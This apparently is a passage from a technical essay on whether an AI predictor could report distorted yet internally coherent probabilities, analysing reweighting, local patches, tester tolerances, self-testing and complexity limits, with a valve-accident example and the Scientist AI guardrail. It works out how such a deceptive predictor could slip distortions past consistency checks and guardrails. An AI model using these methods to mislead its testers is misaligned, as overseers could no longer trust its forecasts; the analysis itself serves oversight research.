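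With 1,000 stored worlds, about 140 would contain an accident. The distorter multiplies the weights of those worlds by 0.534, rescales all 1,000 weights, and answers every later question by the same method as the honest program. It could store the new weights and do no extra work after that. The uneven weights make the sample slightly less informative. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 1,000 reweighted worlds are equivalent to about 971 equally weighted ones.

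Meucci's method does this for honest purposes. A bank simulates many market scenarios and prices each security in each one, which can be slow. A manager then states a view, for instance that volatility will be higher than the model predicts. The program keeps the scenarios and prices, and finds the new probabilities closest to the old ones that satisfy the view. The search has one unknown per view, regardless of how many scenarios the bank has stored. *FRESH* (2026) uses the same kind of tilt to make models of individual patients agree with aggregate evidence. It lets the user match some targets exactly and others only approximately, and a distorter that only needed the accident's probability to stay below 0.10 could use the same flexibility.

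Large shifts in belief require much larger samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that reweighting needs a sample of roughly e^L worlds, where L is the relative entropy of the target distribution from the one that produced the sample. For the valve, e^0.017 is barely above 1, so any sample large enough for honest answers is also large enough for the distorted ones.

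The e^L rule holds only when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the full theorem is more precise, with an error bound that includes a term for weights far above the average. This matters when a distorter exaggerates a rare danger. Raising the probability of an accident from one in a million to one in ten takes only 1.06 nats, so the rule would require about three worlds. But a sample of a thousand worlds would almost certainly contain no such accident, and reweighting cannot add one. Playing down a risk is easier, because the worlds that lose weight are either already in the sample or not needed.

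### Adding one factor to a graphical model

A graphical model stores a distribution as a product of small tables, each covering a few variables. For the valve, one table gives the probability of a fault and another the probability of an accident in each state. The tilt adds a third table, or factor, that assigns 0.534 to "accident" and 1 to "no accident". The program then multiplies and sums tables as before.

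Engineers call this operation adding virtual evidence. They attach a dummy child node to a variable and treat that node as observed. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses this method to feed the output of neural networks into a Bayesian network. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) explains that, to reach a chosen probability, one divides the target for each state by that state's existing probability. For the valve, this gives 0.08/0.14 = 0.571 and 0.92/0.86 = 1.070, and their ratio is again 0.534.

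A distorter can also apply the factor to another variable. For example, lowering the fault probability to 0.067 is a tilt on the fault with a factor of 0.286. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) shows how to search several variables for the least evidence that would produce a desired answer. Analysts use this method to test how robust a conclusion is, but a distorter could use it to choose which belief to change.

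Prediction markets give a working example of how much computation it takes to keep probabilities consistent after a change. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes a market in which a trader edits one probability and the software updates all the related ones. The software enters the edit as a factor and runs the junction tree algorithm, a standard method that groups linked variables into clusters and passes results between them. For a fixed treewidth, which limits the size of the clusters, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of variables and linearly with the number of simultaneous edits. Programs that instead list every combination of outcomes can handle only about 20 related yes-or-no variables.

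The market software works the same way whether a trader is sincere or manipulative, but traders lose by being wrong because the payoff is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the honest posterior is right, a trader who moves the accident's probability from 0.14 to 0.08 loses 0.020 units on average for every unit of the market's scaling constant.

A factor on one variable creates no new links between variables, so the clusters stay the same size. A factor on a combination of variables, such as accidents at two unrelated plants happening together, links those variables and can make inference slower. Exact inference may be too hard for the honest model too, but a single-variable factor adds little difficulty.

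### What a trained network would have to learn

A neural network that answers questions doesn't contain a list of possible worlds to reweight. For most subjects, the list would be too long to store. Grünwald and Halpern point out that just recording which of 100 people have a disease gives 2^100 possible worlds. So the fact that reweighting a thousand stored scenarios takes little computation is little evidence about a trained network.

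The network doesn't need the list, though, because it can calculate a tilted answer from a few honest ones. Write k for e^β. Splitting the worlds that fit a query into those with an accident and those without gives

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × [1 + (k − 1) × P(accident | x, y)] / [1 + (k − 1) × P(accident | x)].

For the fault, this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.466 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.466 × 0.14), which again comes to 0.164. The predictor can therefore compute each distorted answer from three honest answers with a little arithmetic, no matter how many other questions the tester might ask. If the honest answers are only roughly coherent, as Potash found in current models, their errors carry over into the distorted answers.

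This shows that little extra computation is needed, but it doesn't show that training would find the formula. The network would have to do the calculation internally or learn the shifted answers directly, and in both cases generalize to questions its training never covered. Experiments with implanted false facts could test whether networks can learn such a switch and its consequences.

Some training methods are designed to produce a tilt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, of all models with a given average reward, the tilted version of the starting model is closest to the original in relative entropy. But that tilt reweights the model's possible outputs. This makes rewarded outputs more common but doesn't necessarily keep answers to linked questions coherent. A network trained this way might learn to answer 0.08 about the accident without changing its answers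 to linked questions.

The Scientist AI design comes closer to having a list of worlds. When its predictor averages over the Explainer's statements, a hidden process could reweight them much as Meucci's program reweights scenarios. The reader would then see a fault probability of 0.164 and matching accident rates, and would find no error in the arithmetic.

### Where the shift meets the data

The tilt changes answers that nobody needed to distort, including some about things people can check. According to the general formula in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), each expected value changes with β at a rate equal to its covariance with the favoured feature. The answer about the fault changes because faults and accidents are correlated, while answers about things unrelated to accidents stay the same.

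Jeffrey's rule also limits how far answers can move. An unconditional answer changes by 0.06, the drop in the accident probability, multiplied by the difference an accident makes to that answer, so it can never move by more than 0.06. Conditional answers can move further. For example, the accident rate for faulty valves falls from 0.5 to 0.348. Because a tilt only rescales existing probabilities, facts that are certain under the honest posterior remain certain.

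Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. If inspectors recorded only whether each valve was faulty, they would typically need about 670 valves before the evidence favoured 0.2 over 0.164 by 20 to 1. If they also recorded accidents, about 150 valves would be enough. The cruder repair, which lowers the fault probability to 0.067, would fail the faults-only test after about 31 valves.

The distorter can also keep an answer accurate if people check it often. Adding a second factor that favours faults (β of about 0.30) and strengthening the one against accidents (to about −0.81) keeps the probability of a fault at 0.2 and that of an accident at 0.08. The accident rate becomes 0.308 for faulty valves and 0.023 for sound ones, and the relative entropy rises from 0.017 to 0.023 nats. People can no longer detect the distortion from fault records alone, but they can now detect it from records of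 faults and accidents together after about 120 valves instead of 150.

This objection identifies a real weakness, but consistency tests can't exploit it. Whatever factor the predictor changes, people who count accidents can still detect the distorted answer. Counting accidents works well for valves, because there are many of them and they fail often enough. It works poorly for a decision that comes up once, or for a harm that has never happened.

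### Goals that need several shifts

One factor is enough only if all the answers that the distorter wants to change depend on one belief, and that may not be the obvious belief to change. A tilt on "harm" lowers the log-odds of harm equally whether or not the system releases an answer, so it doesn't change the difference that the Scientist AI guardrail measures. Similarly, in the valve table, a fault raises the log-odds of an accident by 2.94 both before and after the tilt. A distorter that only played down harm would get past a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm, but not past the Scientist AI guardrail.

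The distorter would have to shift its belief about what releasing the answer does. Suppose the honest posterior gives probability 0.3 to the hypothesis that a certain kind of reply is dangerous. If the hypothesis is true, releasing the reply raises the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.5, and if it is false, releasing it changes nothing. Release then raises the log-odds of harm by 1.46. If the distorter lowers the hypothesis's probability to 0.03, the increase shrinks to 0.25, which might fall below the threshold. This is still one change of belief, and it would affect every judgment about such replies, but at 0.25 nats it is much larger than the valve's change.

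A plan with unrelated parts needs a separate factor for each part. When the targets overlap, adjusting one disturbs the others, so the distorter must solve for all the exponents together. Meucci's program does this efficiently for a stored sample. *Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints* (2012) adjusts a Bayesian network's probability tables by cycling through the constraints until all of them hold. It reports that the basic procedure "in general is very expensive". Breaking the problem into smaller local ones saved a great deal of computation.

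Using many factors can also make the answers harder to compute. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show that the known families of efficient probabilistic models stay efficient with virtual evidence. But they also construct functions for which ordinary sums are easy and sums with virtual evidence are hard, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A single factor can't cause this, since it only splits each sum in two. With n factors, the same method could require 2^n sums.

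A predictor that relies on stored samples needs more of them as the number of independent shifts grows. Lowering the accident probability from 0.14 to 0.08 at 100 independent plants is a shift of 1.7 nats, which requires about six sampled worlds by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. At 1,000 plants the shift is 17 nats and requires about 32 million worlds. A graphical model avoids this rapid growth because it can handle each plant separately with its own small table.

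Bengio and colleagues already count a predictor that gives too much weight to a hidden explanation among the coordinated distortions they expect to be rare. They also argue that deviations across many answers tend to move a predictor into a different loss band. The tilt shows that such a deviation can be small. It affects every answer connected with accidents, yet it adds at most 0.020 nats of expected loss to any unconditional answer.

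With the tilt, the estimate of rarity should also count separate changes of belief instead of false judgments. One change might be enough for the chatbot guardrail. But if a harm requires thirty unrelated false beliefs, each with its own factor, training has to produce all thirty by chance, and the argument from rarity becomes much stronger again.

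## The view that changing only the nearby answers is enough

On both of the earlier views, a distorter has to change every answer connected with the one that serves its goal. The argument for changing only the nearby answers is that this is more than the distorter needs to do, because testers allow for some error and have time for only a limited number of questions.

### How a shift fades from link to link

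As under Jeffrey's rule, a distorter that raises the probability of a proposition A by s, without changing how another proposition B depends on A, has to raise the probability of B by

s × [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)].

The difference in brackets is the strength of the link. For the valve, a fault raises the probability of an accident from 0.05 to 0.5, so the link from fault to accident has strength 0.45. The link from accident to fault has strength 0.714 − 0.116, or about 0.6, so tilting the accident probability down by 0.06 lowered the fault probability by only 0.036.

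Only a perfect link has strength 1. In a chain where each proposition depends directly only on the one before it, the strengths multiply, so a shift shrinks at every imperfect link. A link that reverses the truth value with probability δ passes on a fraction |1 − 2δ| of any shift. For example, if a proposition agrees with its predecessor four times in five, the link between them passes on 0.6 of the shift. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey the general theory in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*.

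Polyanskiy and Wu describe work by Boyen and Koller that uses this fading in programs that track a hidden, changing state and have to round off their estimates at every step to save memory. Each step adds a rounding error but also shrinks the errors left over from earlier steps, so the total stays bounded. A local patch relies on the same effect to keep a contradiction from spreading.

Influence fades more slowly when several routes connect two propositions. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the combined influence by the probability that some route survives when each proposition is kept at random with a probability equal to its link strength. Two links of strength 0.6 along a single route pass on at most 0.36 of a shift. If two separate intermediate propositions connect the first to the last, the bound rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.50.

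### A patch of about 120 answers

Suppose each proposition has three others that depend on it, each of those has three more, and so on, and each link passes on 0.6 of a shift. The distorter reports 0.6 for the first proposition when its best estimate is 0.5. The tester has a tolerance of 0.01.

| Steps from the distorted answer | Propositions at that step | Shift needed for coherence |
|---|---|---|
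| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0216 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.0130 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.0078 |

At the fifth step the required shift falls below the tolerance, and the distorter can stop. It has to move 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 answers besides the first. If the tree has twenty steps, it contains more than five billion propositions, and all but these 121 can keep their honest probabilities.

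The patch also loses less accuracy than a full shift would. If every honest probability is 0.5 and the objective scores each proposition separately, shifting the answers up to the fourth step adds about 0.12 nats of loss in total, compared with about 1.0 for shifting the answers at all twenty steps.

The figure of 120 depends heavily on the strength of the links. With links of strength 0.8, the shift stays above 0.01 for ten steps and the distorter has to move 88,572 answers. The tester's tolerance matters nearly as much. Potash found that GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the median difference was only 0.3. At the original link strength, the distorter has to move 39 answers if the tester tolerates 1.5 points and 1,092 if the tester tolerates 0.3.

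Counting propositions also understates how many answers must change, because a tester can ask about each proposition in many contexts. Suppose the tester asks for the probability of the first proposition given that some proposition five steps away is true. The honest answer is 0.54, and the answer that fits the distortion is 0.64. The distorter has to make a similar change whichever of the billions of distant propositions the tester puts in the context. It can't store all these answers, so it needs a rule, such as applying exponential tilting to questions about the 121 nearby propositions and answering all other questions honestly. Such a patch is a shared shift with a boundary, and the distorter has to work out which side of the boundary each question falls on. A trained network may struggle with this, because attempts to edit a single fact often mishandle its consequences.

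### How much a tester has to overlook

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found that at most 0.206% of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent for any combination of model and subject, so every tester has to tolerate some incoherence. How much depends on the model and on how confident it is. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For a model called Jev, the average gap was 0.142 when its answer was between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when its answer was at most 10% or at least 90%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was around 0.3 whether the model was confident or not. A tester who tolerated a gap of 0.142 would overlook the whole distortion of 0.1 in the tree, and the distorter wouldn't have to change any other answer.

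Some tolerances allow even plain logical errors, including the one that Paleka and colleagues apply to their check on conditional probability. Suppose the valve's distorter returns 0.08 for an accident but keeps the honest 0.714 for a fault given an accident and the honest 0.10 for a fault and an accident together. It then rates an accident with a faulty valve as more probable than an accident of any kind. Yet the answers pass, because the guaranteed profit, which this check measures with logarithmic scores, is about 0.0065, below the threshold of 0.01. Comparing the two probabilities directly would reveal the mistake, so testers have good reason to check strict logical relations separately.

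A tester can detect some of what fading hides by pooling many small discrepancies. In the tree, each of the 243 propositions at the fifth step should have moved by 0.0078 but didn't. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, a single answer can't reveal the patch. Averaging the errors over all 243 answers reduces their standard deviation to 0.0019, so the missing shift is about four times as large.

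Mossel and Peres (2018), in *Information flow on trees*, study how much can be inferred about the first proposition from the truth values at a distant level of such a tree. The number of true propositions at that level remains informative at any distance if the number of dependants times the square of the link strength exceeds 1. If the product is below 1, the count eventually becomes uninformative. The same threshold determines whether averaging a predictor's answers helps, provided that their errors are independent and equally large. In the example the product is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so averaging works slightly better the further out the tester goes. With links of strength 0.5 the product would be 0.75, and averaging would work worse with every step. The tester also has to ask hundreds of questions about each suspect answer, and errors with a common cause don't average out.

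### Logical entailment does not fade

Changing only the nearby answers is much less likely to be enough when claims are linked by strict logic. If A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A, however long the proof that connects them. Suppose a distorter raises the probability of a mathematical conjecture from 0.3 to 0.5. Every known consequence of the conjecture now needs a probability of at least 0.5, including one that takes fifty steps to derive. If the distorter lowers the conjecture's probability instead, the probabilities of its consequences don't have to change, but the probability of anything that entails the conjecture may also have to fall.

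When two propositions entail each other, the link has strength 1 and passes on the whole shift. If every link in the tree were like this, all five billion propositions would have to move by 0.1, and the distorter could not stop at any step.

### Programs that test and correct themselves

Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem since 1990, and for some kinds of knowledge their results count heavily against changing only the nearby answers. The problem is how to check whether a program computes a certain function when no one can prove it correct or try every input. Comparing it with a second program may not help, because both may contain the same mistake. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to check such a program against itself. A self-tester uses the program's answers on random inputs to judge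 whether it is right on most inputs. A self-corrector uses a program that is right on most inputs to find the right answer for any input.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method with a program that finds the remainder when x is divided by R. The corrector splits x at random into two numbers, runs the program on each, and adds the two remainders, subtracting R if the sum is R or more. If the program is wrong on a fifth of all inputs, a split gives a wrong result at most two-fifths of the time. The most common result over many splits is therefore almost certainly right, even if the program is wrong about x.

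A program that returns 0 for every input would pass a test on sums alone, because 0 + 0 = 0. Warmbrand's tester therefore also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

### One altered answer among a million

The simplest case to analyse is a function that takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit. Adding two strings means adding each position separately without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. Every linear function returns 1 if the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, the function that uses the first and third of three bits returns 1 for 110 and 1 for 011. The two strings add up to 101, for which the function returns 0, as linearity requires, because 1 + 1 = 0.

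The linearity test picks x and y at random, evaluates f at x, y and x + y, and accepts if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions, proves that a function which passes with probability 1 − ε differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. When ε is small, that fraction is closer to ε/3.

Suppose a predictor answers honestly on all 1,048,576 20-bit strings except one, v, whose value it flips. A random test can reveal this only if v is x, y or x + y, a 3 in 1,048,576 chance. A tester who runs 1,000 random tests has a 0.3% chance of finding the altered value, and needs about 242,000 tests for an even chance. O'Donnell notes that a tester can be certain a function is linear only by querying every input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that random testing works well when violations are widespread, as they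 are for a function far from linear. A function with one altered value is extremely close to linear, so almost every random test passes.

By contrast, a test built around v almost always detects the altered value. The tester picks y at random and compares f(v) with f(y) + f(v + y). The two sides disagree unless y is v or the string of all zeros, which are only 2 of the 1,048,576 choices of y. Taking the majority value of f(y) + f(v + y) over repeated random choices of y recovers the true value of f(v).

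The vote still works when the predictor has altered many other answers. If it has altered a tenth of them, each vote is right at least 80% of the time, and the majority of 15 votes is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal proof that, for any function that passes the linearity test often enough, this correction produces a single value for each input and the corrected values form a linear function.

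Pairing each string y with v + y, which gives 524,288 pairs, shows how many answers the distorter must change to remove every contradiction. In the honest function, the two values in each pair add up to f(v). Once the distorter flips f(v), they must add up to the opposite value, so it has to change exactly one answer in every pair, or half of all the answers. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of their inputs. Even to win only the majority vote about v, the distorter would have to change one answer in more than half of the pairs, so it would need over 262,144 changes, and a patch of 120 answers would not work.

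One small change to the rule can produce all half a million changed answers. If the honest function counts the ones in a certain set of positions, the distorter can add a single position to that set or remove one from it. This kind of redundancy therefore rules out changing only the nearby answers, but it leaves the shared shift, made by changing the rule, nearly as simple as before.

The shared shift produces a new function that is wrong on half of all inputs. A tester who knows the true values for ten random strings has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of noticing an error. Knowing the true values for 20 suitably chosen strings, such as those with a single 1, is enough to work out the entire function.

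### Random questions and targeted ones

The tester can check each answer before relying on it, without knowing where the distorter has made its patch. O'Donnell emphasises that the correction works for every input, whereas a direct query to a nearly linear function gives the right value only for most inputs. *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020) uses this correction inside a larger test. When the test needs the value for a string z, it picks a random string a and queries z + a and a, so an error at z does no harm.

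The plant's managers could do the equivalent by working out the accident probability from the answers about the valve before deciding whether to keep the plant running. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a tester can make a similar check by comparing the predictor's direct answer with one averaged over the Explainer's statements.

However, the correction for linear functions has an advantage over the check on the valve, because it hides from a stateless predictor which string the tester is interested in. The predictor receives y and v + y in separate queries, and each, taken alone, is equally likely to be any string. To mislead the tester about v, it would have to distort its answers to random strings, and so make errors everywhere. If the predictor remembered earlier queries, it could add the two strings, find v, and alter the second answer to match. Warmbrand calls the underlying property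 random self-reducibility, which means that one can calculate the answer to a hard question from the answers to several random ones.

A tester who suspects that a predictor has understated the probability of a minister resigning could ask for the probability that the minister resigns and it rains in Oslo that day, and then for the probability that the minister resigns and it stays dry. By the law of total probability, the two answers should add up to the original forecast. The tester could invent endless checks of this kind, but each one mentions the resignation, so the predictor can recognise it and lower its answer to match. Questions that seem to concern something else would be a better test, but for many forecasts they are hard to find.

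Testers cannot count on better questions to reveal every distortion, because cryptographic results show that there are some planted deviations that no efficient black-box test can detect.

### Which parts of world knowledge are redundant

The MIT course handout *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* notes that self-testing and self-correction are possible only for certain classes of functions. Warmbrand lists multiplication of integers, and of matrices and polynomials over finite fields, among the functions that a program can correct in this way. Suppose a predictor gives 3,186 for 47 × 68. The tester can split 47 into 19 + 28 and 68 into 40 + 28, ask for the four smaller products, and add them to get 760 + 532 + 1,120 + 784 = 3,196. Other splits give the same total, and none of the smaller questions mentions 47 or 68. To keep 3,186 consistent with its other answers, the predictor would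 have to falsify a large part of the multiplication table.

Physical quantities that appear in many equations are nearly as redundant. The speed of light equals the frequency of any radio wave in empty space times its wavelength. If a predictor overstated the speed by 1%, it would also have to misstate the wavelength for every frequency, or the frequency for every wavelength, and a tester could choose the frequency at random. Because these equations are exact, the full 1% error carries through to the wavelengths and to anything else calculated from them, so many independent measurements could expose the change. A quantity that enters few calculations, such as the melting point of an obscure compound, is much easier to misstate.

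Dates come somewhere in between. Elizabeth I was born in 1533, became queen in 1558 at 25, and died in 1603 at 69. A distorter that moved her birth to 1530 would have to change her age at every dated event in her life and the gap between her age and everyone else's. Each of these answers would shift by the full three years, however far it is from the original change. But almost all the affected answers concern her directly, and the distorter could leave most of the history of the period alone because most events don't depend on how old she was.

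A forecast of a single event usually has the fewest ties to other answers. Suppose the honest posterior gives a minister a 30% chance of resigning by June and a 24% chance of resigning by March. If the distorter lowers the June figure to 20%, it has to lower the March figure too, since anyone who resigns by March has also resigned by June. It must also adjust paraphrases, the negation, and questions about who will hold the post in July. Other links are probably weak. If the resignation changes the probability that the government loses its next big vote by only 0.1, distorting the resignation forecast by 0.1 requires shifting the vote forecast by 0.01, which is within the tolerance in the tree example.

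Unfortunately, people are most likely to rely on a predictor for answers of this last kind, because they have less need to ask when they can work out an answer by many independent routes. Whether a particular plant will have an accident this year, or whether a particular reply will harm a particular user, depends on details that few other questions involve. The redundancy that makes arithmetic so hard to distort therefore gives little protection to the judgments people use to decide whether to act.

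Patching takes more work when a goal requires more patches. If each of the 10,000 false judgments in the chatbot example needed its own patch of 120 answers, the distorter would have to change 1.2 million other answers. It could avoid most of this work if the patches overlapped, but then it would be close to making a shared shift. A local patch is therefore most useful for a goal that depends on one decision, such as keeping a single plant open.

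## Is a false but consistent account harder to compute than the honest one?

A distorter has to find numbers that are consistent with each other, whether it changes one underlying belief or patches a few answers. An honest predictor has to do this too, so the comparison depends on how much computation the distortion adds.

### Deciding whether probabilities fit together

The underlying problem is probabilistic satisfiability, which is the task of deciding whether a single distribution over possible worlds can give every statement in a set its assigned probability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem to George Boole in 1854 and credits Nils Nilsson with bringing it to artificial intelligence in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, repeat Nilsson's example, in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3 and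 "if A then B" has probability 0.6. These probabilities are inconsistent. "If A then B" is false whenever A is true and B is false, which has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the statement can have a probability of at most 0.5.

Someone who checks only a few of a predictor's answers at a time can miss a contradiction in the larger set. Suppose a predictor accepts a claim that someone has coloured a map of Europe in red, green and blue with no two neighbours alike. It gives each country a probability of 1/3 for each colour, and gives neighbours no chance of matching. Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another. The answers about any three of them are coherent, because three countries can have three different colours, but the answers about all four are incoherent. At most one of the four can be red, so their probabilities of being red can't add up to more than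 1, yet the predictor's add up to 4/3.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues used this kind of construction to prove that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

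Deciding whether three colours are enough for an arbitrary network of countries and borders is NP-complete. If a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three produces all the predictor's answers. If no valid colouring exists, no distribution fits the answers. Each statement in the proof involves at most two propositions, so checking consistency is hard even when the statements are short. It is also NP-complete for conditional probabilities, which are what a predictor returns.

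Some patterns of statements are easy to check for consistency. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for statements that link propositions in pairs without forming loops. The tree of propositions that the local patch had to cover has this shape, so a distorter could check such a patch quickly.

The same hardness limits the tester. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) proves that, once statements combine two or more propositions, no polynomial-size list of linear constraints can guarantee coherence, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. A tester who relies on such a list will therefore miss some contradictions. A tester who looks for a Dutch book instead must check that the bets pay in every possible world, and finding the world where they do worst is also NP-complete in general. Leaked incoherence includes only contradictions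 that a tester could find, so a distorter can ignore those that are too hard to find.

### Honest prediction is already hard

A Bayesian network is a graphical model that gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. The valve example is a network with two variables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact conditional probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). A network can encode a logical puzzle so that one of its probabilities shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

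Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. According to the textbook section *Probabilistic Inference*, this is true for any permitted error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and no fast method can guarantee a smaller one unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Under a similar assumption, fast randomised methods can't either.

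These results imply that honest predictors are sometimes incoherent as well as inaccurate. A network's tables determine every other probability in it, so a predictor that reports the tables correctly but gets one conditional probability wrong contradicts itself. Any predictor that is fast on all networks, even an honest one, must contradict itself or misreport the tables on some of them. Bengio and colleagues describe a single pass through their predictor's neural network as quick and intuitive but potentially incoherent, and they expect the Explainer's slower chains of statements to improve coherence. Computational hardness alone therefore doesn't distinguish a distorting predictor from an honest one.

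All of this concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. Huggins describes a fast randomised method that Dagum and Luby published in 1997 for networks without extreme probabilities. It requires that, for each possible value of a variable, the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability in the table does not grow too fast with the size of the network. For the valve, the largest ratio is 10, because a fault raises the accident probability from 0.05 to 0.5. After the distorter tilts the accident's probability down to 0.08, these figures become 0.027 and 0.348, and the ratio is about 13, which is still well within the easy range.

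Coherence is also easy for a predictor that doesn't have to be accurate. Such a predictor could pick one possible world and assign each statement 1 if it is true in that world and 0 if it is false. It would never contradict itself, and it could evaluate any combination of statements in a single pass. Coherence is hard when the predictor must also match particular probabilities, such as those the evidence supports.

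A false account can take less computation than the honest one because the predictor can choose a simple account. A predictor that attributed every accident to operator error would have less to calculate than one that considered corrosion, weather and maintenance. But people can check many of the predictor's answers, and these have to stay close to the honest posterior. Most of the false account therefore has to match the honest one, including the parts that are hard to compute.

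### A small story that may be hard to find

Georgakopoulos and colleagues also show that if any distribution over possible worlds fits n answers, then some distribution with at most n + 1 worlds fits them too.

The proof treats each world as a list of n zeros and ones showing which of the n statements are true there. Each list is a point in n-dimensional space, and a coherent set of answers is a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. In two dimensions, for example, every point inside a polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon.

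Suppose the valve's distorter has given only two answers, 0.164 for a fault and 0.08 for an accident. Three worlds are enough to produce them:

- a fault and an accident, with weight 0.08
- a fault without an accident, with weight 0.084
- neither, with weight 0.836

To keep 1,000 answers consistent, the distorter needs at most 1,001 of the 2^1,000 possible worlds. Recording whether each of the 1,000 statements is true in each world takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and the worlds' weights take roughly the same order of space. A conditional answer counts as two because the distorter must also set the probability of the condition.

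Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, prove a similar result about an observer who assigns probabilities to the players' moves in a game. The observer knows the game will end in an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. There may be exponentially many equilibria, but K coherent constraints can always be satisfied using at most K + 1 of them.

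The bound shows that a small story exists but not how to find it. In the map example, anyone who has a valid colouring can write down the three worlds immediately, but finding a valid colouring is NP-complete. A distorter that starts from the honest distribution can often avoid this search, because reweighting that distribution gives a coherent story.

A story made for a few answers may also answer other questions badly. The three-world story for the valve contains no accident with a sound valve, so it gives such an accident a probability of zero, and an engineer who asked about one would notice something odd. For a stateless predictor, n has to count every question a tester might ask. Then n + 1 worlds could be far too many to store, in which case the distorter would need a rule that generates the answers.

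Questions about the effects of actions are harder still, and the Scientist AI guardrail relies on them when it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) studies models in which only a few worlds have positive probability. If the constraints can include sums and products of probabilities, deciding whether some such model fits a set of causal claims is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. This is provably harder than NP. The story must now specify how each world would respond to each action, in addition to listing the worlds.

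### Improvising and answering from a fixed story

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the others ask yes-or-no questions about it. The first player can cheat by choosing no object and giving whatever replies are convenient, as long as some object still fits them all. Twenty questions allow about a million sequences of replies, but the cheater only has to keep one of them consistent. A distorter that remembers the conversation can likewise distort whichever answers turn out to matter and ignore questions nobody asks.

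The improviser must also check each reply against the transcript. When the replies are probabilities, it has to find the range that its earlier answers allow. After giving 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B, it can give "if A then B" any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Preto and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of games, no polynomial-time method can find the ends of this range to arbitrary precision unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. They also show how to find each end by repeatedly halving an interval and testing coherence. Getting within 0.001 takes about ten tests, but each test may be hard, and the transcript grows with every reply.

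An honest predictor needs none of these tests, because it can calculate each answer from the evidence without looking at its earlier ones. The improviser can save work by keeping a list of worlds that fits the transcript so far and answering from it. It then has to search only when its goal calls for an answer the list doesn't support.

Early distortions also restrict later ones. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reports an argument by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues that a lie limits what the liar can later say without contradicting himself. They conclude that a liar should tell the weakest lie that will deceive. A predictor distorting its answer about the valve would then report 0.099 instead of 0.08, which is still low enough to keep the plant open.

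A stateless predictor has no transcript, so it can't improvise across queries and must answer from a story fixed in advance. It never has to search during the conversation, because it calculates each answer from the false story much as an honest predictor calculates it from the true one. The work of making the story consistent therefore happens during training instead of during the conversation.

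### Questioning suspects in separate rooms

Complexity theorists have studied how much a questioner gains when those who answer can't adapt to one another's replies. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes two provers who try to convince a verifier with limited computation that a claim is true. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi but are questioned in separate rooms and can't anticipate the interrogator's random questions.

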